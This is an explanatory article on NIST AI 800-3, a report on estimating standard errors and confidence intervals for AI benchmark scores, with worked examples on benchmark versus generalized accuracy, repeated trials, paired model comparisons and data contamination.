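# NIST AI 800-3: Statistical Models for AI Benchmark Results

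## What NIST published and why benchmark scores need error estimates

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to test what a system can do. The result is usually a single score, the percentage of correct answers, which developers, buyers and governments use to rank systems. Like any measurement, the score has some error. A model that scores 80% on one set of questions might score 77% or 83% on a similar set. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer the same question differently on different attempts.

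In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, published a report on how to estimate that error. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model of their evaluation and disclose its assumptions. They separate a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and show how to estimate the latter with generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. They tried the method on simulated data and on 22 language models' answers to three popular benchmarks.

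### The document and the centre behind it

Andrew Keller, Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, Ryan Steed, Anita Rao, Julia Sharp and Amanda Bergman wrote NIST AI 800-3. The report comes from two parts of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Information Technology Laboratory, and is number 800-3 in the agency's Trustworthy and Responsible AI series. NIST created the publication record on 17 February 2026 and announced the report on 19 February.

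NIST's announcement, *New Report*, calls AI 800-3 a report and a publication. In the trade press, Jamison (2026) called it guidance in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, which also mentions a separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, that does set out recommended practices. "Report" is the better word for AI 800-3, because its abstract is that of a research paper, with two contributions, a simulation, an experiment and findings. The report is not binding, and NIST writes that no single formula suits every evaluation and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. NIST hopes that people who evaluate, build, use and buy AI systems will read it, and notes that naming a commercial model in the report implies no endorsement.

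CAISI has had three names in about three years. The government announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, according to ea-crux-project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's website. The latest change followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" in their non-statutory documents, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is. The centre's new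 name is the title of a NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By 24 November the agency was using the new initials in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on a draft. Documents from before the order, including NIST AI 800-3, keep the older name.

The centre's job at NIST is to lead evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, including tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. To judge whether one country's model is ahead of another's, the centre needs error estimates, which show how large a gap in scores could arise by chance.

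### Three faults in common practice

NIST finds three faults in the way evaluators commonly analyse and report benchmark results.

Evaluators rely on unstated assumptions. For example, an evaluator who asks each question once and reports the score assumes that one attempt is typical of the model. An evaluator who adds the usual margin of error assumes that the questions are independent. That assumption fails if ten questions concern the same table of data, because a model that misreads the table will probably get all ten wrong.

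Evaluators also conflate different notions of performance. "The model scored 80%" may describe performance on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions in general, and readers often cannot tell which the evaluator meant.

Finally, evaluators misstate the uncertainty. A buyer may pay more for a model whose lead was due to luck if the margin of error is too narrow, or dismiss a real lead if it is too wide.

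NIST says only that common approaches "may" make these mistakes. Where they do, it considers the results "difficult or impossible to interpret" and unsafe to base decisions on. Confusing different notions of performance is arguably the root problem, because nobody can calculate the right margin of error for a quantity they have not specified.

### Items, trials and errors

Suppose a language model correctly answers 158 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science test and one of the three benchmarks in the NIST report.

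Each question is an *item*, and each attempt by the model at an item is a *trial*. The evaluator in the example ran one trial per item, but could have asked every question ten times, for a total of 1,980 trials. Repeated trials are useful because language models usually generate text partly at random. A model may answer a question correctly in seven trials out of ten, and the evaluator could not learn this from a single trial. The *score* of a trial is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's score on the whole benchmark is the average of its trial scores, 158 ÷ 198 = 0.798, or about 80%.

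The *estimand* is the quantity the evaluator wants to know, and the 80% is an *estimate* of it. If the evaluator wants to know how often the model would correctly answer graduate-level science questions of this type, the estimand is the model's success rate over a very large supply of such questions. The score on 198 of them only approximates that rate.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and its target over repetitions of the evaluation. Evaluators seldom repeat a whole evaluation hundreds of times to observe that distance. They estimate it from the spread of scores within one run. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of spread, depends only on the share *p* of right answers:

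standard deviation = √(*p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(0.798 × 0.202) ≈ 0.40

Dividing by the square root of the number of items turns the spread of single scores into the error of their average:

standard error = 0.40 ÷ √198 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many questions, here 792 instead of 198.

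A *95% confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With this many items, the standard method is to extend the range 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 74.2% to 85.4% for the model in the example. People often read the 95% as the chance that the true value lies inside this one interval, but that is a different claim and needs further assumptions.

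Now suppose a second model answers 166 of the questions correctly, scoring 83.8% and leading the first by four points on a leaderboard. Its interval runs from 78.7% to 89.0%, so the two intervals mostly overlap. If the errors of the two scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, nearly as large as the lead, and luck could easily account for the ranking. But both models faced the same questions, so a hard set would have lowered both scores. A question-by-question comparison can therefore be more precise than this calculation suggests, but it requires each model's results on individual questions, which the two percentages don't provide.

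A standard error describes how much a score would vary if the evaluation were repeated. The evaluator in this example could repeat it with 198 new questions each time or with the same 198. The figure of 2.9 points applies when the questions are new. For a claim about only the original 198 questions, NIST finds that this simple calculation makes the interval too wide.

None of these figures accounts for mistakes that would recur in every repetition. For example, if the answer key is wrong on five questions, it will be wrong on them each time, and the standard error will not reflect those mistakes.

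### The three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models, which were among the most capable of their time. They accessed the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send questions to a model on a company's servers.

GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a larger collection named GPQA. Their writers call them "Google-proof" because skilled people from outside the field do badly on them even with access to the web.

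BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, each with its own questions. In "Penguins in a Table" the model solves word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies" it decides whether a logical argument is valid.

Global-MMLU Lite is a short, multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Evaluators use it to compare a model's knowledge and reasoning across languages and cultural settings.

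Leading models now answer nearly every GPQA-Diamond question correctly. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page in September or October 2026, with 96.3%. The firm gives 65% as the score of experts with doctorates, but that figure appears to be for all of GPQA. The small reference website labindex gives an expert score of 81.3% on the Diamond questions, which is a fairer comparison and still puts the best models about 15 points ahead.

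On 4 September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-Diamond from its main index of model capability, saying it was saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top to be told apart. Vals AI, another testing firm, no longer runs the benchmark on new models and has archived its results page, *GPQA Diamond*. The final top three on that page, as of 1 September, were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 95.45%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%.

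A score of 95.45% is equivalent to 189 correct answers out of 198. The second model's score is equivalent to 188.5 and the third's to 187.5, and the half questions suggest that the firm averaged over more than one trial per question. First and third place are 1.5 questions apart, but the standard error of the leading score, by the formula above, is about 1.5 percentage points, or three questions. The order of the top three could easily have been different on another 198 questions of the same kind.

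Some of the few remaining questions may also be flawed. According to labindex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the practical ceiling near 95%. This estimate is second-hand, and the best models have since scored above that ceiling. Epoch AI may have overestimated the number of faulty questions, or models may sometimes pick the official answer to a faulty question. With four options, guessing would produce the official answer a quarter of the time.

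## The two quantities that one accuracy score can stand for

Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's *benchmark accuracy*, its performance on a fixed set of items, from its *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential items similar to them. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 science questions, and the leading models might well rank differently on another 198. That matters to someone who plans to ask a model new science questions, but not to someone who only wants to know how well it answers the existing ones.

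### Definitions

Both quantities are averages of *p*ᵢ, the chance that a model answers item *i* correctly in a single trial. If the model would get item 12 right in 70% of a very long series of trials, then *p*₁₂ = 0.7.

This chance depends on the model's settings as well as on the item. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the reasoning benchmark MuSR. The model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). It averaged 29.0% over 50 answers per question when it chose tokens partly at random. Evaluators therefore need to state the settings along with the model's name.

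Benchmark accuracy is the mean of the chances over the *n* items in the set:

benchmark accuracy = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The observed score only estimates this mean, and the estimate improves with more trials per item.

For generalized accuracy, the evaluator treats the *n* items as a sample from a much larger set, the *superpopulation*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this set as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Every item in it has its own chance *p*, and generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over the whole superpopulation, which statisticians write as an expected value:

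generalized accuracy = E[*p*]

Zhang and colleagues model an evaluation as two random steps. The first draws the items, and with them the values of *p*ᵢ, from a distribution with mean μ. The second determines the result of each trial, which is correct with probability *p*ᵢ. In this model, μ is the generalized accuracy, and benchmark accuracy is the mean of the *p*ᵢ values drawn. If the items are drawn at random, benchmark accuracy equals μ on average, so the same score can estimate both quantities, but with a different margin of error for each.

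In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) extends the distinction from average accuracy to other summaries of the chances, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time.

### A model that solves 150 questions out of 200

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a model always solves 150 of them and never solves the other 50. Then *p*ᵢ is 1 for 150 items and 0 for the rest, and the benchmark accuracy is

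(150 × 1 + 50 × 0) ÷ 200 = 0.75

This 75% figure needs no margin of error, because the model would solve the same 150 items if the evaluator ran the benchmark again.

The generalized accuracy is much less certain. If the 200 items are a random sample, another sample might contain 143 items that the model can solve, or 158. The usual standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% plus or minus 6 points. The evaluator would need more items to narrow this interval. Running every item a hundred times would not narrow it, because the extra trials provide no information about items outside the set.

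A second hypothetical model has a 75% chance of solving each item, both in the benchmark and in the superpopulation. Its benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both exactly 75%, but it too might solve 143 items in one run and 158 in the next. This time the variation comes from luck in answering, and repeated trials would average it out. An evaluator who ran each benchmark item once could not tell which kind of model had produced a score of 75%.

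Real models can be closer to the first kind. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs per prompt (99 × 5) as independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

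### Which quantity answers which question

A company that builds software on a commercial model has to move to a newer version when the developer retires the old one. If the company keeps a fixed suite of test tasks, it wants to know whether the new version still passes them. Benchmark accuracy is the relevant quantity because the company needs results for only these tasks.

Even then, the average can hide declines on individual items. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose by 1.9 points. But performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of its items, meaning that the success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to check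 for false alarms, the same criteria flagged almost no items. A company whose software relies on one of the items that declined should look at the individual values of *p*ᵢ as well as their mean.

Choosing a model for new work depends on generalized accuracy. Miller imagines a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for an application that involves coding and mathematics. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, but the application's users will bring different problems. The 95% interval for the difference on problems of this kind runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon. Dreadnought is still the better choice on this evidence, but the coding test alone doesn't establish that it is better at coding.

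Sometimes the larger population is real and the evaluator can sample from it. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) is about language models that decide which abstracts belong in a systematic review, a structured survey of the research on a question. If researchers already have the right answer for every abstract in one review, they have the whole population, and the paper calls sampling error "meaningless" there. If they check a random subset to decide whether to trust the model with the rest, they do need a margin of error. Even with every abstract, they may want a margin of error for the model's inconsistency, because its answers can change between runs.

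Leaderboards are harder to classify, because readers use them for both purposes. Suppose model A always solves 150 of the 200 items and model B always solves 154. B solves 20 items that A misses, and A solves 16 that B misses. B is certainly two points better on this benchmark, but the 95% interval for its lead on similar items runs from −3.9 to +7.9 points, so A could easily be the better model on new questions. NIST notes that some pairs of models in its GPQA-Diamond results may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

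Many published rankings are unreliable when applied to new questions. In the LeetCode experiment, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 pairs adjacent in the ranking. The paper introducing the Python library *evalci* (2026) re-analysed another public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Ye considers the fixed set the right target for comparing two models on the same problems, but favours the superpopulation for broader questions, such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems that models can solve. On this view, a leaderboard operator can rank models by benchmark accuracy, but a claim that the winner is "best at science" depends on generalized accuracy.

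NIST wants evaluators to start from the goals of the evaluation when choosing between the two, and to define the chosen measure explicitly. It considers generalized accuracy reasonable when evaluators want to make broader statements about a model, which it says they often do. For the model in the example, an evaluator could state the choice briefly by writing "75% on these 200 questions" or "75%, plus or minus 6 points, on questions of this kind".

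### What counts as a similar item

The words "of this kind" are the weak point of generalized accuracy, because nobody has a list of the items in the superpopulation. Statisticians have long argued about such populations. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) criticise researchers who study crime and punishment for assuming that their data are a random sample from some larger population. If researchers define that population only as the one from which their data could be a random sample, the definition is circular. Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

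Berk and Freedman's main example is a survey of women living in a shelter for victims of abuse. A researcher who describes only the current residents needs no statistical inference. A researcher could instead treat them as a random sample of the residents of all local shelters over the past year. That population is real, but shelters don't admit people at random. A researcher could also treat them as a sample of all the residents the same social forces could have produced, but then both the population and the sampling are imaginary.

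Generalized accuracy often resembles this last case. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items, and only 7.0% used random sampling alone. Items written by hand appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, and data reused from existing benchmarks appeared in 42.6%.

Some creators select heavily from a large pool of questions. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reduced 3,000,000 candidates to 500 using fixed rules, a language model and finally human judgement. GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions come from a collection of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA-Diamond's creators kept only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

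Selection can also depend on what the benchmark measures. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). These models will therefore probably score lower on the benchmark than they would on all the questions the experts submitted. *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations* (Sterba, 2009) demonstrates the general problem with a simulation in which selecting cases by their outcome biased the results.

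"Similar to GPQA-Diamond" could therefore mean any graduate-level science question, any question written under GPQA's rules, or any such question that also passes the Diamond filter. NIST's phrase "similar to those in the benchmark" fits all three, and a model may well have a different accuracy on each. An unnoticed feature of the questions can matter too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers, which are hard for language models.

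### Replies to the objection

One defence goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose approach Sterba contrasts with Jerzy Neyman's. Neyman based inference on random selection from a real, finite population, while Fisher allowed researchers to start with a statistical model of how their data arose and estimate its parameters. The population is then hypothetical and infinite, made up of all the values the model could generate. For a benchmark, the evaluator might assume that item difficulty follows a certain distribution and estimate the average chance of success under it. The evaluator doesn't have to list the unseen items, because the assumptions define the population.

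Fisher's approach requires assumptions that are reasonable given how the researcher selected the sample, and a model that includes any features of the selection that affect the results. For example, the model should include the subject if a benchmark's creators chose questions separately from several subjects, and the passage if several questions concern the same passage of text. In Sterba's simulations, ignoring a division into four strata (groups sampled separately) made one standard error 49% too large, and ignoring clusters of related cases made it 55% too small. She notes that psychologists often leave such features out of their models. Fisher accepted that even when a model includes them, a non-random sample provides no statistical basis for conclusions about a particular finite population.

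Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model's assumption of independently sampled prompts may be inaccurate, because prompts can come from the same subjects or sources. Acknowledging this would not satisfy Berk and Freedman, who want researchers to explain why the process that produced the data is equivalent to random sampling. They doubt that anyone could do so for the shelter. Benchmark creators are in a somewhat better position if they have documented who wrote the questions, under what instructions, and which ones they discarded.

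Evaluators can also make a narrower claim, about only the items that the same process would produce. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, are generally strict about statistical inference from non-random samples. They accept that a superpopulation is sometimes plausible if a stable system produced the data and will keep producing more, but they want researchers to state the period over which the system is stable. For a benchmark, the system would be the same writers following the same instructions and applying the same filters. Evaluators could test this claim by commissioning another 200 questions from these writers and comparing the scores.

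Zhou and colleagues show how narrow the claim may have to be to stay accurate. They used the most recent free, public problems on LeetCode, so the nearest population they could define was the problems released in a window ending on 22 March 2026. Their set included every such problem from that window rather than a random sample. They therefore call the superpopulation reading "an idealisation" and also report results for the fixed benchmark.

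An even narrower claim covers only the cases observed. Hirschauer and colleagues discuss a survey of the 100 students who happen to be in a classroom on a Monday morning. A researcher can imagine a random process behind the students' answers, but the conclusions then apply only to those 100 students. The equivalent for a language model is benchmark accuracy, which concerns new trials on the same items.

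A better solution, where possible, is to draw the items at random from a real pool. Xu and Wu chose their mathematics questions this way, picking 100 at random from the 452 olympiad problems in Omni-MATH hard. They can generalize to all 452 without having to imagine a pool, but generalizing to mathematics as a whole still requires judgement. Bean and colleagues recommend that creators of new benchmarks use random or stratified sampling.

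The objection is strong against a claim such as "75%, plus or minus 6 points, on science questions", because nobody sampled the benchmark's questions from science questions in general. It is weaker if the claim covers only questions that the same people would write and filter in the same way. The 6-point margin then has a definite meaning, but a buyer whose questions differ from the benchmark's must still decide how far the result applies.

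### Questions that leak into training data

Language models learn from text, much of it from the web. If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, they may end up in that text, and a model can memorise them. Researchers call this *contamination*. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material makes contamination more likely. Zhou and colleagues chose recent problems partly to limit it, but say this doesn't rule it out.

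Contamination separates the two accuracies. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any question of a certain kind, and 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions then leak into its training data. If the model memorises those 100 perfectly, its benchmark accuracy becomes

(100 × 1 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 200 = 0.80

The 80% is the correct benchmark accuracy, because the model does answer these 200 questions that well. But memorising the answers to old questions has not helped it with new ones, so its generalized accuracy is still 60%.

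The usual 95% interval around a score of 80% runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, far above the true 60%. Extra trials won't help, because the model will recall the leaked answers every time. If half of a larger benchmark with 2,000 questions had also leaked, the interval would shrink to 80% plus or minus 1.8 points, making the evaluator more confident in the wrong score.

The standard error doesn't reflect bias from leaked questions, just as it doesn't reflect mistakes in the answer key. No formula can detect this bias from the scores alone, because a model that had memorised half the questions and a model with a genuine 80% success rate could produce identical lists of right and wrong answers. Comparing two models on the same questions doesn't remove the bias either, because the leaked questions may be in only one developer's training data.

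Evaluators need other evidence, such as the contents of the training data or the model's performance on questions it cannot have seen. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. A lower score on unseen questions points to contamination only if those questions are as hard as the old ones, so evaluators who want to measure the gap should write and filter the new questions in the same way as the old.

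## Estimating accuracy by averaging, and how wide the error should be

NIST calls the calculation used so far the *simple average method*. It divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items. The resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. They are valid for generalized accuracy, and evaluators can narrow them by running more trials per item. Both findings follow from splitting the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) into two parts.

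Much current practice goes back to a 2024 paper by Miller, of Anthropic, which applied formulas from survey research and experiment design to language model evaluations. The paper recommended that evaluators report standard errors, repeat trials, compare models question by question, adjust for groups of related questions, and check in advance that a benchmark is large enough for its purpose.

### Two sources of variance

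The first source is randomness in the model's answers. If a model has a chance *p*ᵢ of answering item *i* correctly, the variance of a single score on that item is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This variance is zero when the model always or never solves the item and peaks at 0.25 when *p*ᵢ is 0.5. The *within-question variance*, *W*, is the average of these variances over the items.

The second source is the choice of items. The *between-question variance*, *B*, is the variance of *p*ᵢ across items. It is zero if the model has the same chance of success on every item, and large if that chance is high on some items and near zero on others.

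For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so only luck in answering can change the score. Averaging *k* trials of each item divides the variance by *k*, and averaging over *n* items divides it by *n*:

variance for benchmark accuracy = *W* ÷ (*nk*)

For generalized accuracy, the evaluator could also have drawn different items. The *law of total variance* gives the combined effect. It adds the average variance with the items fixed, which is *W* ÷ (*nk*), to the variance that comes from drawing the items. The latter is *B* ÷ *n*, because the evaluator averages over *n* independently drawn items:

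variance for generalized accuracy = *B* ÷ *n* + *W* ÷ (*nk*)

Zhang and colleagues prove the same formula for their two-step model of an evaluation. In both cases the standard error is the square root of the variance.

With one trial per item, the second formula becomes (*B* + *W*) ÷ *n*. For right-or-wrong scores, *B* + *W* equals *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean accuracy, so the formula gives the square of the simple average method's standard error. That standard error therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of items, as generalized accuracy requires. The standard error for benchmark accuracy should exclude it.

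### The calculation for 198 items

Suppose a benchmark has 198 items, as GPQA-Diamond does, and a model has a mean accuracy of 80% with *B* = 0.10 and *W* = 0.06. A model would have these variances if it always solved 68% of the items, never solved 8%, and had a 50% chance of solving each of the other 24%.

With one trial per item, the simple average method gives a standard error of √(0.16 ÷ 198), or 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.6 points. For benchmark accuracy the correct standard error is √(0.06 ÷ 198), or 1.7 points, and the interval is plus or minus 3.4. More trials narrow both intervals, but by very different amounts:

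| Trials per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.4 points | ±5.6 points |
| 2 | ±2.4 | ±5.0 |
| 10 | ±1.1 | ±4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.4 |

Adding trials can't bring the margin for generalized accuracy below 4.4 points, because *B* ÷ *n* doesn't depend on *k*. The second trial achieves almost half the possible improvement. Miller advises adding trials until *W* ÷ *k* is much smaller than *B*, after which more trials make little difference.

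Repeated trials reduce the standard error more for some models than for this one. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, with 50 trials on each of 756 questions, the standard error was 1.00 points. It would have been about 1.65 points with one trial per question.

The 1,980 scores from ten trials of each item aren't independent. Treating them as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 1.8 points, which is wrong for both quantities, as in Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode experiment. Miller warns against this calculation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the formula for confidence intervals, but elsewhere uses item averages because repeated trials of one item aren't independent.

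The correct calculation for generalized accuracy is barely harder. The evaluator averages the ten scores for each item, then applies the simple average method to the 198 averages. The variance of these averages already includes *B* and *W* ÷ *k*, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the two separately.

### Why one trial per item cannot reveal *W*

Benchmark accuracy does require a separate estimate of *W*, and one trial per item can't provide it. A single run can't distinguish a model that always solves the same three quarters of the items, where *W* is zero, from one with a 75% chance on every item, where *W* is 0.1875.

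The standard estimate of a variance from *k* scores also fails for a single trial, because it divides by *k* − 1, which is then zero. The evaluator then knows only that *W* lies between zero and *m*(1 − *m*). The simple average method in effect assumes the maximum, so its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide.

Two trials per item are enough to estimate *W*. For each item, the evaluator multiplies the share of right answers by the share of wrong answers and by *k* ÷ (*k* − 1), then averages the results over all items. An item that the model solves in seven trials out of ten contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × 10/9, or 0.23. With two trials, the estimate is half the share of items that the model gets right once and wrong once. The model in the example would do this on about 24 of the 198 items, or 12%, which gives the correct value of 0.06.

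Evaluators sometimes run the whole benchmark several times and measure the spread of the total scores. This also estimates the error in benchmark accuracy, but it discards most of the information. Wang (2025) simulated a model answering 100 questions by coin toss in each of five runs in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

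The totals are still useful for checking whether the trials are independent. Zhang and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst single runs of several models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance formula implies a gap of about 2.3 points among 50 independent runs, and the observed gap was also 2.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, it implies about 3 points, but the observed gap was 18.6. Something, such as a fault in the set-up, probably affected many questions at once in some of the Llama runs. A standard error that assumes independent trials would not reveal such a problem.

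An evaluator estimating *B* also has to correct for luck, which makes some items look easier or harder than they are. The variance of the item averages therefore overstates *B* by *W* ÷ *k*, and adding items doesn't remove this bias. When Wang compared models on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimates of the variance between questions had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

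### More trials or more items

Running a benchmark costs money, so evaluators often have a fixed number of trials. Spreading those trials over more items gives a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy than repeating them on the same items. In the example, 1,980 trials spread over 198 items give a margin of error of 4.5 points, while one trial on each of 1,980 items would give 1.8. Mustahsan and colleagues show the same effect with 400 trials and a *B* five times as large as *W*, where four trials on each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of ten. Repeated trials make sense once the evaluator has used every available item, as is normal with a published benchmark.

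How much they help depends on the share of the variance that lies between questions, *B* ÷ (*B* + *W*), known as the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0.625 in the example. Mustahsan and colleagues measured it by running models with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. The correlation ranged from 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest level to 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest. In that last case, about 70% of the variance was luck, so a single run was weak evidence of which tasks the model could do.

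Mustahsan and colleagues also propose trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises with it. That rule is doubtful. A model with a 99% chance of answering each item correctly is almost perfectly consistent, yet its intraclass correlation is zero because that chance doesn't vary between items. The standard error of the improvement is a better guide.

Lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, reduces the luck in its answers but may not reduce the total variance. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower setting. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. *W* falls from 1/6 to zero, but *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4.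 The variance of a single run stays the same, and repeated trials can no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift in real comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8 most of the variance came from luck in answering, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, but the total stayed about the same.

Miller suggests another way to remove luck when a model answers a multiple-choice question without first writing out its reasoning. The evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score. This makes *W* zero and leaves *B* unchanged. The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it.

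### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 198 items, again with ten trials each. For simplicity, assume it has the same *B* and *W* as the first, although at 84% their sum would be slightly smaller. The usual test divides the difference between the scores by the standard error of that difference. The result is called *z*, and by convention the difference is statistically significant if *z* exceeds 1.96.

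For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.55, or 0.78 points, and *z* is about 5, so the second model is clearly better on these 198 items. For generalized accuracy, the same calculation gives a standard error of 3.3 points and a *z* of only about 1.2.

The second calculation treats the models as if each had answered its own random set of items, although both answered the same ones. A *paired* comparison accounts for this. The evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's on each item and applies the simple average method to the 198 differences. If the correlation between the two models' chances of success is 0.6, pairing reduces the between-question variance of the difference from 2*B* = 0.20 to 2*B*(1 − 0.6) = 0.08. The standard error falls to 2.2 points and *z* rises to about 1.9. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points, so the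 result is still just short of significance.

Neither pairing nor repeated trials would have achieved much alone, as the values of *z* for generalized accuracy show:

| Comparison | 1 trial per item | 10 trials per item |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Paired | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Pairing makes repeated trials more useful because it removes much of the variance between questions but none of the variance from luck. After pairing, luck in a single trial contributes a variance of 2*W*, or 0.12, and the questions contribute 0.08. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that luck usually contributed more than the questions. For typical models on the 164 coding problems of HumanEval, the smallest significant difference was 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either alone, and 2–4 points with both.

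Adding items would still be the quickest way to reach significance in the example. If the lead stayed at four points, the evaluator would need either 23 more items, with ten trials each, or about 49 trials per item on the existing 198 items.

Pairing doesn't change the error when comparing two models' benchmark accuracy, because one model's luck on an item is independent of the other's. With enough trials, even a trivial difference in benchmark accuracy becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each question correctly. Wang would use benchmark accuracy only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions, and considers it a mistake that the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, allow only for luck. NIST is less strict and lets the evaluator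 choose which quantity to estimate.

Evaluators can use the same variances to plan a comparison. Miller defines the *minimum detectable effect* as the smallest true difference that an evaluation would find significant with a chosen probability, usually 80%. In Miller's example, also with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation mistakenly uses a between-question variance of 1/9 for the paired difference, while Miller's assumptions give 1/12. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repeated trials help slightly more than the example shows.

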